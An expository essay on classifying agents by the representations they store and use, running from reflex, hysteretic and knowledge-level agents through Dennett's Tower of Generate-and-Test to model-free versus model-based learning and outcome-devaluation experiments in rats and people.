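# Classifying agents by the representations they can store and use

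## What does it mean for an agent to store and use a representation?

An agent, in the broad sense common in artificial intelligence, is a system that receives observations and takes actions that affect what it observes next. A rat in a maze, a chess program, a robot vacuum cleaner and a person driving to work are all agents in this sense. Agents differ in what information they can store and use. Some respond only to the present input. Others keep some information about the past, or a model of how their surroundings work. People can also think about things that are far away, prepare for needs they do not yet feel, and decide on Monday what to do on Friday. Philosophers and AI researchers have used these differences to classify agents.

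Such schemes depend on the idea of a representation, which is roughly something in the agent that stands in for something else. In machine learning, the word often covers any internal state between a network's input and its output. Yetman (2025) objects in *Representation in large language models* that a word used this broadly no longer picks out anything of much theoretical interest. To classify agents by their representations, we first need to describe plainly what an agent does from one moment to the next, and then define the word more strictly.

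### The agent loop

Suppose a robot enters a corridor with a lamp at the entrance, a junction at the far end, and nothing in between. The lamp is green if a reward lies to the left of the junction and red if it lies to the right. When the robot reaches the junction, it can no longer see the lamp.

At each moment *t* the robot has an observation, oₜ, and a memory state, mₜ, which is whatever it carries over from the moment before. Two rules govern the rest. The *policy*, π, picks the action:

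aₜ = π(mₜ, oₜ)

The update rule, U, produces the next memory state:

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

The action changes the environment, the environment yields a new observation, and the loop starts again. With a green lamp and a short corridor, a run looks like this:

| Moment | Observation | Memory state | Action | Next memory state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | green lamp | empty | go forward | "left" |
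| 2 | bare corridor | "left" | go forward | "left" |
| 3 | bare corridor | "left" | go forward | "left" |
| 4 | junction | "left" | turn left | empty |

A *reflex agent* chooses its action using only its current observation, so its policy ignores mₜ. A reflex robot sees the same junction whether the lamp was green or red, so it cannot base its turn on the colour. If the two colours are equally common, it goes the right way half the time.

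At the other extreme, an agent could keep its whole *history*, the full sequence of observations and actions up to the present, and update it by adding each new entry. But the history keeps growing, and as *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) points out, a bounded agent cannot retain histories of arbitrary size, so it has to compress them. The robot in the table uses only three memory states (empty, "left" and "right"), whether the corridor is four steps long or four thousand.

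Authors write the loop in slightly different ways. Wilson (2025), in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, and Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, let the policy read the memory state alone, and feed each new observation into memory before the agent acts on it. Not much hangs on this. If zₜ is the pair (mₜ, oₜ), then the action depends on zₜ alone, and the next pair depends only on zₜ, the action and the new observation, which is their version of the loop. (Keeping the observation separate makes reflex agents easier to spot. In the other notation even a reflex agent needs a memory, to hold the latest observation.)

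The loop also covers learning. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* counts anything in the agent that experience changes as part of its state. The update rule therefore covers a robot that changes its own policy with experience, and no third rule is needed to rewrite π. "Memory state" is thus broader than memory in the everyday sense, and includes the adjusted weights of a neural network as well as a note about a lamp.

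### Traces and representations

The robot's memory state, as described so far, need not represent anything. It is a lasting effect of the lamp, and such effects are common. A representation also stands for something, can misrepresent it, and guides behaviour because of what it stands for.

Standing for something takes more than carrying information about it. Two variables carry *mutual information* when the value of one reduces uncertainty about the other. Yetman gives the usual formula:

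I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X), the entropy of X, measures how uncertain X is on average, and H(X|Y) measures how much of that uncertainty remains once Y is known. If green and red are equally likely, the lamp has an entropy of one bit, and a memory state that always matches it carries one bit about it. The lamp also carries one bit about the robot's memory, though nobody would say that the lamp represents the memory. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, counts the asymmetry of representation among the widely agreed constraints on theories of representation, along with the possibility of error and of representing things that do not exist.

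The difference between carrying information and representing is clearest in cases of error. Suppose a working robot develops a fault, and its update rule begins to write "right" for green and "left" for red. The memory state still carries the full bit, because anyone who knew of the fault could recover the lamp's colour from it every time. But the policy still turns left on "left", so the robot now always goes the wrong way. Mutual information is the same before and after the fault, so it cannot explain why the faulty robot is mistaken. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) treats information as always true and representations as possibly false.

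Yetman illustrates the third mark with a map of Toronto. Finding a street with the map depends on what it shows, whereas soaking up spilled milk with it depends on the paper, and a blank sheet would do as well. To distinguish these cases, we can alter the state and see whether behaviour changes in a way that fits its content. If an experimenter switches the robot's memory from "left" to "right" halfway down the corridor, and the robot then turns right, its turn depended on the state in the appropriate way. An agent can use a representation without succeeding, as when a walker reliably gets lost by following a map aligned with a reversed compass.

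Tree rings fail this test. Their number increases with the tree's age, so they carry information about it, but Martínez observes that nothing in the tree uses this information. If severe droughts and fires leave an old tree with fewer rings than its years, a forester who counts them will get its age wrong, but the mistake is the forester's, since the rings only result from what happened to the tree. They can still serve as a representation for the forester. Many theories generalise this point by requiring both a producer, which creates the representation, and a consumer, which uses it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) similarly holds that a state can have high mutual information with the environment without representing anything if the system's later operations on it are not sensitive to what it is about.

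Knowing that a state is a representation does not tell us what it represents, and Martínez treats these as two questions. The robot's "left" could be a record that the lamp was green, a claim that the reward lies to the left, or an order to turn left. It could also be both a claim and an order, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls a "pushmi-pullyu" representation. The robot turns left in every case, so its behaviour on this one task does not show which reading is correct.

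### The thermostat

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two bonded metals. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes a circuit that turns on the furnace. Does the strip represent the temperature?

There is a decent case that a thermostat's strip represents the room's temperature. On Fred Dretske's account, which Martínez summarises, a representational system is one that has the function of indicating how things stand. The manufacturer put the strip there because its bend varies with the temperature, so the strip has a function that it can fail to perform. The same bend controls the furnace. A hot lamp under the thermostat will make the bend misrepresent the room's temperature and keep the furnace off even when the room is freezing.

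One doubt is about where the function comes from. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* compares a thermometer with a rock. Both convey information, and a natural way to distinguish them is that the thermometer has a function which the rock lacks. It remains open, though, whether the thermometer represents anything in itself or only for someone. The thermostat is a slightly better candidate because the furnace responds to the strip even when nobody is looking, but the thermostat's function still comes from its manufacturer.

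The other doubt is whether the word "representation" helps explain what the thermostat does. A description of the strip, the contact and the furnace already explains all of its behavior. Yetman borrows a contrasting example, a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. A purely physical account of the squirrel needs a new explanation for each set of conditions, whereas a goal and a sense of where things are explain all of its routes together. The thermostat has only one route from cold to heat, so describing it as having a representation unifies little. By this measure it is a marginal case at best, though theorists whom Martínez calls liberal count many borderline states as representations and have no obvious reason to exclude this one.

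### Storing and using

The metal strip in a thermostat bends according to the room's current temperature and keeps no record of past temperatures. If the bend is a representation, the thermostat uses it without storing it.

In the loop, an agent stores information when its update rule lets an observation affect the memory state and preserves that effect through later updates. It uses information in the memory state when the policy draws on it, or when the update rule draws on it to work out a new state. An agent can do either without the other. Suppose that the robot also records how bright the lamp was and carries the number to the junction, where the policy ignores it. The number is stored but has no use. The robot may also use information without storing it, if it estimates its distance from the wall ahead, sets its speed by the estimate, and overwrites the estimate a moment later.

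Storage and use require different evidence. A researcher can show that the robot stored the lamp's colour by reading it from the robot's memory at the junction. To show that the robot uses the colour, the researcher has to change the memory state and observe what the robot does.

Good performance also doesn't show where the information is stored. In a wide corridor, even a reflex robot could solve the task by steering to the left wall on green and to the right wall on red, following that wall, and turning towards it at the end. The robot's position would then record the lamp's colour, and each observation along the way would be enough to determine the next step. Martínez mentions that some theorists accept that the external world can bear content, but the robot's position does not qualify under a definition that requires an internal state.

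### Realism and instrumentalism

A *world model* is a representation of how the world changes, including what would follow from each action. Philosophers disagree about what it means to say that an agent, such as a delivery robot, has one. Realists hold that representations are real internal states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes this as the view that ascribing mental states to an agent is appropriate only if it has the right internal states with the right contents. Instrumentalists hold that when we ascribe representations to an agent, we describe a pattern in its behaviour, and that doing so is appropriate when it supports successful predictions.

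The instrumentalist view owes much to Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes a way to predict behaviour called the intentional stance. The observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. This procedure can also sort agents by how much one has to ascribe to them to predict their behaviour. For Dennett, a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He finds that it works on people and most mammals, and more modestly on clams and thermostats. The label "instrumentalist" fits him only in part, because he calls belief a perfectly objective phenomenon, though one that an observer can discern only by adopting the stance.

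Two delivery robots illustrate how the realist and instrumentalist views differ. One stores a street map and computes its routes. The other stores a table, which an engineer compiled from the same map, with the correct turn for every combination of corner and destination. On an ordinary day they drive identically. A realist will want to look inside before saying which of them has a world model, and will probably credit only the first. An instrumentalist who has seen only ordinary days has no reason to treat them differently. If a street closes, the first robot needs one correction to its map to find new routes, while the second needs a new entry for every trip that used the street. Their behaviour now differs, so the instrumentalist can distinguish them too. The two views come closer as the range of situations widens, but realists still look for evidence in the mechanism, while instrumentalists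 run further tests of behaviour. Yetman asks the realist question about large language models (whether they work by processing representations or entirely by memorisation and table look-up) and concludes that representations drive at least some of their behaviour.

Arguments for realism about representations often start from error. Miłkowski argues in *Representationalism and Rationality* that learning from mistakes requires misrepresentation, so fallible rational agents must have real representations that play a causal role in their behavior. This is persuasive for an agent that can work out what it got wrong, but less so for a simple controller that adjusts its response after every miss, because the controller can do this without any of its states ever being false.

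The philosopher Frances Egan takes a position in between. She holds that the internal states are real but treats their content more pragmatically, as something scientists ascribe for explanation. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies doubt that the states and their content can be separated so cleanly, because researchers rely on ascriptions of content to identify the causal structures in the first place. Shea points out in *Representation and Agency* that instrumentalism, unlike realism, requires some coherence among the representations it ascribes.

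The three marks given earlier refer to an internal state, which suggests a realist view. An instrumentalist can keep the wording but read "internal state" as shorthand for the pattern.

### Enough for what?

We can now ask three questions about any agent. Which kinds of representation can it store and use? How much must it represent to act well? And when are its representations enough to make one of its movements an action?

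The second and third both concern what is enough, but for different purposes. For acting well, the standard is performance, and Sinha and Mahajan ask when an agent can choose actions from its memory state as well as it could from its full history. In the corridor, a memory with three possible states is enough, because a more detailed record of the journey would not earn the robot more reward. What is enough depends on the task. If the reward also depended on the lamp's brightness, the same memory would not be enough.

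Performance is not relevant to the third question. In the agent loop, every output is an "action" by definition, including the thermostat's. Philosophers usually mean something narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard theory on which a movement is an intentional action when the right mental states (desires, beliefs, intentions) cause it in the right way. Philosophers disagree about whether this is too demanding for simple organisms. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, holds that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency.

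The answers to this question can differ widely, as a trip to the kitchen shows. A woman wakes at night wanting milk and goes to fetch a carton she remembers in the fridge, forgetting that she emptied it that morning. When she opens the door, the light comes on and her pupils narrow. The narrowing depends on the light reaching her eyes at that moment, and remembering the carton would not improve it. On the standard theory of action, it is not an action, because no desire or belief of hers produced it. Her walk to the fridge is an action, because her desire for milk and her stored belief about a carton she couldn't see caused it. But that belief was false, and she would have stayed in bed if she had remembered emptying the carton.

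## How do AI researchers class agents by what they remember?

The last chapter of Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson's 1987 textbook, *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out an early series of agent types. According to ProofWiki's list of the book's contents, the chapter starts with tropistic agents, then covers hysteretic agents, knowledge-level agents and some refinements.

A *tropistic* agent, or reflex agent, acts on its present input alone. (A tropism is a movement like a plant's turning towards light.) O'Reilly's *Stimulus–Response Agents*, an extract from a later textbook by Nilsson, describes an early example, Grey Walter's *Machina speculatrix*, which was a wheeled device with photocells and two vacuum tubes that moved towards moderate light and avoided bright light. A *hysteretic* agent also has internal states, which earlier inputs can change. The word comes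 from physics, where hysteresis means that an effect depends on past as well as present conditions. A *knowledge-level* agent's internal state is a set of sentences, from which it infers what to do.

### The functions that define each class

In *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge defines three classes that closely match these: purely reactive agents, agents with state, and deliberate agents. In his notation, S is the set of possible environment states, P the set of percepts (what the agent's senses deliver), A the set of actions, I the set of internal states, and D the set of possible databases, each of which is a set of sentences in first-order logic.

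| Class | Perception | Memory update | Choice of action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tropistic | see: S → P | none | action: P → A |
| Hysteretic | see: S → P | next: I × P → I | action: I → A |
| Knowledge-level | see: S → P | next: D × P → D | action: D → A |

The second row is the agent loop in the version where the agent updates its memory before it acts.

The last two rows have the same structure. A database is one kind of internal state, so every knowledge-level agent is also a hysteretic agent. Numbering the states of any hysteretic agent and storing a sentence such as "State(17)" would also turn it into something like a knowledge-level agent. A knowledge-level agent differs in how it gets from its database to an action. Wooldridge's deliberate agent takes each possible action *a* in turn, tries to prove the sentence Do(a) from its database, and performs the first action for which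 it succeeds. If it can't prove Do(a) for any action, it looks for one that its database does not rule out, meaning one for which it cannot prove "not Do(a)".

In the corridor, such a robot might store Lamp(green) and At(junction), along with a rule that these two together imply Do(turn-left). This format lets new sentences combine with old ones. If somebody adds a sentence about a blocked exit, every inference that depends on that exit can change without anyone rewriting the robot's behaviour case by case. The sentences can also be false. In Wooldridge's example, an agent in an industrial plant stores Open(valve221) when the valve is closed, because a sensor is faulty or the information is out of date.

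The name "knowledge-level" goes back to Newell's *The Knowledge Level* (1981), his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. A knowledge-level description covers what an agent knows and what its goals are, but leaves out how the machine works. The hardware therefore need not store the sentences that express the agent's knowledge in the form a logician would use.

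Wooldridge also defines a *standard agent*, which chooses its action from the whole sequence of environment states so far, and observes that agents with state are no more powerful than standard agents. The two are equally powerful only if the number of internal states is unlimited. An agent that can store its entire history can imitate every standard agent, but one with a fixed number of states cannot imitate them all. artint.info's *Agents and Environments* describes a shopping agent that buys four dozen rolls if it has fewer than five dozen and the price is less than 90% of the average over the last 20 days. Because the oldest price drops out of the average each day, the agent has to store the recent prices separately rather than as a running total, but it can forget older prices.

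Some simulation research still uses the older labels. *IRM4MLS* (2013), a model for simulations that run on several levels, has one behaviour function for tropistic agents and another for hysteretic ones. An agent can belong to several levels but has a single memory for all of them, because separate memory functions would make it hard to keep its internal state coherent.

### How many memory states does the corridor need?

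In Wooldridge's terms, two environment states are indistinguishable to an agent if both give it the same percept. This is often harmless. The thermostat in his example cannot detect whether John Major is Prime Minister, but this does not affect how well it heats the room. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, point out that an agent may need memory when two states look the same but call for different actions.

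The junction at the end of the corridor is such a case, which is why a reflex robot finds the reward only half the time when green and red are equally likely. Turning at random would not improve its chances. If it turns left with probability *p*, its chance of success is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

whatever the value of *p*. One stored bit raises this to certainty, because the robot only needs to tell "left" from "right". (It can do without the third memory state, "empty". It always passes the lamp before it needs the bit, so the bit's starting value makes no difference.)

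Now let the lamp show one of *k* equally likely colours, and let the junction have *k* exits, with a different exit correct for each colour. If the robot can arrive at the junction in only *n* memory states, where *n* ≤ *k*, and has a fixed response to each, it uses at most *n* exits. It can then be right for at most *n* colours, so its chance of success is at most *n/k*. Choosing at random does not help either, because a random policy does no better on average than the best of the fixed policies it mixes. To guarantee success, the robot needs *k* distinguishable memory states, or log₂ *k* bits.

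With eight colours, a reflex robot succeeds one time in eight. A robot with one bit of memory can succeed one time in four, with two bits half the time, and with three bits every time. With five colours, the formula gives about 2.3 bits, so a memory made of two-way switches needs three.

The amount of memory the robot needs depends more on the number of exits than on the number of colours. If the lamp had eight colours but the junction had only two exits, one bit would still be enough, because the robot could store which exit to take and forget the colour.

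The length of the corridor does not change the number of bits, but it does matter for an agent that simply keeps its most recent observations. Russell and Norvig describe a driver who cannot tell from a single camera image whether an older car's rear lights are brake lights. Keeping the previous image solves the problem, because the driver can then see two red lights come on together. A corridor robot with the same kind of memory would fail, since by the time it reached the junction its previous image would show only bare corridor. (If several unreliable lamps lined the corridor, the robot would do better to store a probability for each exit, which is a simple belief state.)

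### From reflexes to learning

Russell and Norvig use an automated taxi as the main example for their series of agent classes. Their 1995 chapter has four classes. Botti's *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) gives the later list of five, which adds learning agents.

| Class | What the step adds | Example in the taxi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple reflex | Rules that link a condition to an action | Brake when the car in front brakes |
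| Model-based reflex | A running description of the world, and knowledge of how to update it | Keep track of a car in the next lane |
| Goal-based | A description of desirable situations | Be at the passenger's destination |
| Utility-based | A number for how desirable each situation is | Trade speed against safety |
| Learning | A way to improve with experience | Brake better after practice |

The simple reflex agent stores rules, but they don't change from one moment to the next. The model-based agent (described in 1995 as an agent that "keeps track of the world") also has an internal state that changes as it drives. When it looks away from the mirror, it can no longer see the cars in the next lane, but it still needs information about them before it changes lanes. To update its internal state, it needs information about how the world changes by itself, for instance that an overtaking car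 will soon be closer, and about what its own actions do, for instance that driving north on the freeway for five minutes leaves it about five miles further north.

A goal adds information about where the agent is trying to go. The reflex taxi's rules about when to turn work for only one destination, so a new destination means replacing all of them. The goal-based taxi needs only the new destination, because it works out which actions will lead there. A goal divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, which is of little help when two goals conflict or when the agent cannot be certain of achieving any of them. A utility function gives each state a number, so the agent can weigh a faster route against a safer one, or a likely success against a less likely but more important one.

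Krishnan (2025), in *AI Agents*, describes learning agents as using feedback to revise their models, decision rules or utility functions. The other classes of agent already store these, so learning adds no new kind of content.

An agent is goal-based or utility-based only if it explicitly represents its goal or utility function. Russell and Norvig point out that any rational agent can be described as having a utility function, and that a goal may be only the standard by which an observer judges the agent. For example, a calculator that finds square roots performs very well by its designer's standard without storing that standard.

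### What the steps have in common

The step from tropistic to hysteretic agents concerns how much an agent stores, and the step from hysteretic to knowledge-level agents concerns the format. Russell and Norvig's goal and utility steps concern the subject of what the agent stores, and their learning step concerns whether experience can change it. These properties can vary separately.

Take the *table-driven agent*, which Russell and Norvig describe in order to reject. It keeps every percept it has ever received and looks up the entire sequence in a table that lists the right action for each one. No agent remembers more of what it has perceived, yet this one has no explicit goal and no model of the world. (It is also hopelessly impractical. For chess alone the table would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries.)

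A chess program that searches ahead from the current board comes above the model-based reflex agent in the series because it has a goal and a model of the game, but it may remember nothing about earlier moves. Russell and Norvig class chess as *accessible*, meaning that the player can perceive the complete state of the game and needs no internal state to track it. Strictly, a player needs to remember whether the king has moved, because that affects the right to castle, but this takes very little memory.

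Learning is also not clearly separate from memory. Suppose a corridor robot has no stored bit, but adjusts its rules after each run according to whether it found the reward. After ten thousand runs it will still succeed only half the time, because it applies the same junction rule whether the lamp was green or red. If it could change that rule as soon as it saw the lamp, it would succeed every time, because the rule itself would hold the bit. The same kind of change therefore looks like learning or like memory depending on whether it happens between runs or within one.

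An internal state doesn't always make an agent more flexible. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If something removes the ball on the way, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. They use the example to show the danger of built-in assumptions, but the beetle's stored record of its place in the routine also seems to override what it currently senses. A beetle that acted only on what it felt in its grasp might have done better.

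### Memory as one feature among many

If the criteria vary separately, they can be listed separately. In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996), Franklin and Graesser define autonomous agents broadly, then add properties to mark out narrower classes. On their definition, an agent is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, in a way that affects what it senses later. A thermostat and a bacterium both qualify, but a payroll program does not, because its output would not normally affect its later input and it stops after each run.

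By their definition, every agent is reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and continuously running. It may also communicate, learn, move between machines, act without a script, or have a believable personality. A class can be any combination of these properties, such as "mobile learning agents". They also sketch a family tree that starts with biological, robotic and computational agents, and divides the computational ones into software agents and artificial life. For software agents, they list five yes-or-no distinctions: whether control is central or distributed, and whether the agent plans, learns, moves and communicates. These alone give 32 possible classes, none of which has to rank above another.

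Memory plays only a small part in this scheme. Franklin and Graesser mention that one could classify agents by how much internal state they have, but they do not develop the idea. The nearest property on their list is learning, which they define as changing behaviour based on previous experience. By that definition, the corridor robot learns something every time it passes the lamp, though they probably did not intend to count this as learning.

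In *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents*, Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic (2009) classify agents in seven ways: by cognition, mobility, interaction, autonomy, learning, cooperation and the type of algorithm the agent uses. The cognitive classification runs from reflex agents through model-based, inference-based and predictive agents to evaluation-based agents. They add that reflex agents can be modelled as automata without memory, while all the other types need some memory.

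They also report that Stefano Mizzaro divides agents by memory. Agents with *no memory* cannot keep what they know, those with *permanent memory* never lose any of it, and those with *volatile memory*, such as people, are in between.

This division is about how long memory lasts, not how much an agent can store. A device that blows a fuse the first time it detects smoke has a permanent memory of one bit, while a person has a vast memory and forgets most things. The middle class is wide, including both people and the corridor robot, which clears its memory after the turn. Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic's classification by algorithm is more useful for judging how much an agent can store. They distinguish agents limited to simpler procedures, such as those of finite automata, from agents that can run any procedure a Turing machine can. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, whereas a Turing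 machine has an unlimited tape to write on.

*A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, 2024, revised version) treats remembering as the lowest level of learning, between no learning and learning in a fuller sense. It also describes Russell and Norvig's second class as agents with memory, which keep track of *past* states of the world. Russell and Norvig themselves describe these agents as keeping track of the *present* state, including the parts they cannot currently see. In the corridor, "the lamp was green" records a past state, while "the reward is on the left" describes the present one.

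Writers on today's AI agents still use the old classes. Botti restates all five to argue that "agentic AI" is largely a new name for ideas that agent researchers worked out decades ago. Krishnan uses the same five, adds hierarchical agents (which split a task into parts and hand them to lower-level agents), and places the types along a spectrum. His examples show how easily the criteria overlap. He lists recommendation systems that model users' preferences under model-based agents and those that improve with users' feedback under learning agents, though many real systems do both. He also gives "rule-based agents" as another name for goal-based agents, although Russell and Norvig defined the simple reflex agent by its rules.

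### Marks on the floor

There is an objection to the whole practice of classifying agents by their internal memory: an agent can store information outside itself, as the wall-following robot did with its position. It can also leave marks. Suppose the reflex robot carries a piece of chalk and can see the patch of floor just behind it. It follows these rules:

- At a green lamp, draw a line while moving forward. At a red lamp, move forward without drawing.
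- In the bare corridor, continue the line if there is chalk behind. Otherwise just move forward.
- At the junction, turn left if there is chalk behind. Otherwise turn right.

The robot is still a reflex agent, but if the floor starts out clean, it finds the reward every time.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation, which assumed that the junction looks the same after either lamp, because the chalk makes it look different. The count of memory states still applies, but to the robot and the floor together. With eight colours and eight exits, the robot would need eight distinguishable marks, one of which could be a blank floor, just as it would otherwise need eight internal states.

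A defender of the classification can add that it covers only what is inside the agent, so the robot is tropistic even though the robot and floor together are hysteretic. Franklin and Graesser likewise hold that a system is an agent only relative to some environment, and on their definition every agent affects what it will sense later. Leaving marks is an especially useful way to do this.

I think this reply succeeds, but it means we can no longer tell from the term "reflex agent" whether an agent's behaviour can depend on the past. The term now describes where information is stored. To predict how well a reflex agent will do, we also need to know whether it can leave marks and whether they will last. To show that a successful robot has an internal memory, an experimenter has to rule out external ones, for example by wiping the floor behind it as it moves.

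If the chalk robot makes a run on green and nobody cleans the floor, the old line will send it left on the next run even if the lamp is red. A robot with an internal bit overwrites the old value each time it sees the lamp, and it also works in a corridor where chalk leaves no mark.

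## What changes when an agent can test an action before taking it?

The textbook series of agent types mostly concerns what an agent stores. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, instead sorts living creatures by how they find out whether a new behavior is any good. He starts from natural selection, in which varied organisms arise, the world tests them, and the better designs survive. His Tower of Generate-and-Test then describes four kinds of creature, which differ in where this variation and testing happens.

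*Darwinian creatures* are born with fixed behaviour, which only natural selection can improve. *Skinnerian creatures*, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat the ones that bring a reward. *Popperian creatures* test options in their heads and reject bad ones before trying them, which, as the philosopher Karl Popper remarked, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". *Gregorian creatures*, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, do the same with the help of tools that others designed, especially words.

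Suppose all four come across a poisonous mushroom. The Darwinian creature eats it or leaves it according to its genes, and over many generations the eaters die out. The Skinnerian creature takes a bite, falls ill and, if it survives, avoids that kind of mushroom afterwards. The Popperian creature has seen another animal sicken after eating one, works out what a bite would do, and leaves it alone. The Gregorian creature avoids it because it has read in a field guide that the mushroom is poisonous.

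| Creature | What varies | What does the testing | What remains afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwinian | Whole organisms | Survival and reproduction | Genes |
| Skinnerian | Actions the creature performs | Reward and punishment | A stronger or weaker tendency to repeat the action |
| Popperian | Actions the creature considers | An inner environment | A choice to try in the real world |
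| Gregorian | Actions the creature considers with the help of words and other tools | An inner environment that draws on other people's discoveries | A choice, and knowledge that others can take over |

### What each kind of testing requires

The tower's levels do not correspond to the classes based on memory. If a builder wires the corridor robot to store the lamp's colour and turn accordingly, the robot has memory, but it is Darwinian because its experience can't change the rule. A robot that adjusts its rules after every run is Skinnerian, but if it can't store the lamp's colour, it will do worse than the Darwinian one.

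Darwinian testing does not require a creature to represent the results of its behaviour. Dennett's favourite example is Wilsson's experiment on beavers, which hate the sound of running water. When Wilsson played recordings of it through loudspeakers, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. In a stream this response helps to build a dam, and a beaver can benefit from it without knowing what a dam is for.

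A Skinnerian creature has to register whether an outcome was good or bad, and this has to change how likely it is to repeat the action that led to it. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) argues that this takes more machinery than learning that a bell comes before food. But the creature doesn't need to remember what the reward was, since a single number for each action would be enough.

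A Popperian creature gets its feedback from what Dennett calls an inner environment, which must contain a lot of information about the outer world and its regularities. Although this inner environment can't be a literal replica, since a replica of a hot stove would itself have to be hot, it must favour roughly the actions that the real world would favour. The creature must therefore represent the outcomes of actions it has not taken, including outcomes that may never happen.

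According to Godfrey-Smith, Dennett has sometimes counted as Popperian any creature that uses information from its environment to filter which new actions it tries, a definition that includes fish. Godfrey-Smith objects that classical conditioning, the kind of learning Pavlov found in his dogs, already provides such a filter. In his view, a creature tests an action internally only if something inside it assesses the consequences. This stricter definition fits the table better, because a filter that ignores an action's consequences doesn't test the action.

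### Cached values and world models

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, has a similar distinction. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* (Shahar, Hauser and colleagues, 2019) describes a *model-free* system as one that uses values cached from the past outcomes of actions. A *model-based* system considers what each action leads to and how the environment moves from one state to another, so in the terms used here it has a world model.

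A cached value changes by trial and error. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives a standard rule for this. Leaving out a term that spreads credit over earlier steps, it is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the stored value of action *a* in situation *s*, *r* is the reward that follows, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the next action in the next situation. The bracket is the *prediction error*, or how much better things went than the stored value predicted. The learning rate, α, sets how far each error moves the value. If the episode ends with the reward, the next value is zero and the rule becomes Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

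Suppose a rat can press a lever, which always delivers a food pellet worth 1, or groom itself, which is always worth 0.3. The stored value of pressing starts at 0, so the early presses happen by accident. With a learning rate α of 0.2, the value rises to 0.2 after one press, 0.36 after two and about 0.99 after twenty. An experimenter then moves the rat to a different cage, feeds it the same pellets and makes it ill, so that a pellet is now worth 0 to it. The experimenter then returns the rat to the cage with the lever.

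If the rat relies on a cached value, pressing is still worth 0.99, because the rule changes that number only when the rat presses. The rat therefore presses. If the experimenter has disconnected the food supply, each press brings nothing and lowers the value by a fifth. The value is about 0.32 after five presses and 0.26 after six, and the rat first prefers to groom after the sixth.

If the rat has a world model, it computes the value of pressing when it needs it:

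value of pressing = probability of a pellet × current value of a pellet = 1 × 0 = 0

Since 0 is less than 0.3, the rat grooms straight away. Before the illness, nobody could have told the two rats apart by their pressing. (The second rat also stores a value, that of the pellet, which its illness has updated. What it has in addition is a stored link from the lever to the pellet.)

### Testing animals and people

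This experiment is called *outcome devaluation*, and Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a classic version in 1981. *Ethanol exposure interacts with training conditions to influence behavioral adaptation* describes the standard procedure. The experimenter lowers the value of the outcome, then measures the animal's responses in a session where the outcome never appears. The experimenter withholds the food because an animal that tasted it again after pressing could learn from the new experience.

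An animal that presses less in this test must have linked the lever to the food, while one that presses as before is acting from habit. Animals can do either, and *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* reports that actions can turn into habits with extended practice. A rat can therefore have a represented goal in its first week of training and no longer use it later, though it presses the same lever for the same food.

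*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports an experiment in which a change in the value of food affected one of the rats' behaviours but not another. The rats had received amphetamine before training, which speeds up habit formation. The experimenters then devalued the food for some of them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. In a test without food, these rats pressed the lever as though nothing had changed, but they went to the food magazine less often than rats whose food was still good, which showed that the devaluation had worked. When pressing produced food again, rats whose food had been devalued pressed less if they had received saline as a control, as the cached-value rule predicts. Those that had instead received eticlopride, which blocks a type of dopamine receptor, pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good.

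*Latent learning*, which the psychologist Edward Tolman made famous, is older evidence against pure caching. A rat explores a maze with no reward, and once food appears there, it finds its way better than an animal that had just begun to learn would. Cached values can't explain this, because there had been no reward to cache. Godfrey-Smith recounts that Tolman introduced "cognitive maps" in 1948 to account for behaviour that conditioning did not seem to explain, such as taking shortcuts.

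A devaluation experiment gives the experimenter only one change in value. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that gives evidence on every trial (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). Seventeen people each did 201 trials. On each trial, they chose between two Tibetan characters. Each character led to its own coloured second stage 70% of the time and to the other character's second stage 30% of the time. At the second stage, they chose between two options that might pay money. The chances of payment drifted slowly, so participants had reason to keep learning.

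Trials with a rare transition help show whether a player relies on cached values or a model of the task. Say the left character leads to pink with probability 0.7 and to blue with probability 0.3, and the right character does the reverse. A player chooses left, lands on blue and wins. A player with cached values becomes more likely to choose left again, because left ended in a win. But a player with a model reasons that blue is now more attractive and that right is the better way to reach it. If the win raises this player's value for blue by 0.2, it raises the value of left by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and that of right by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

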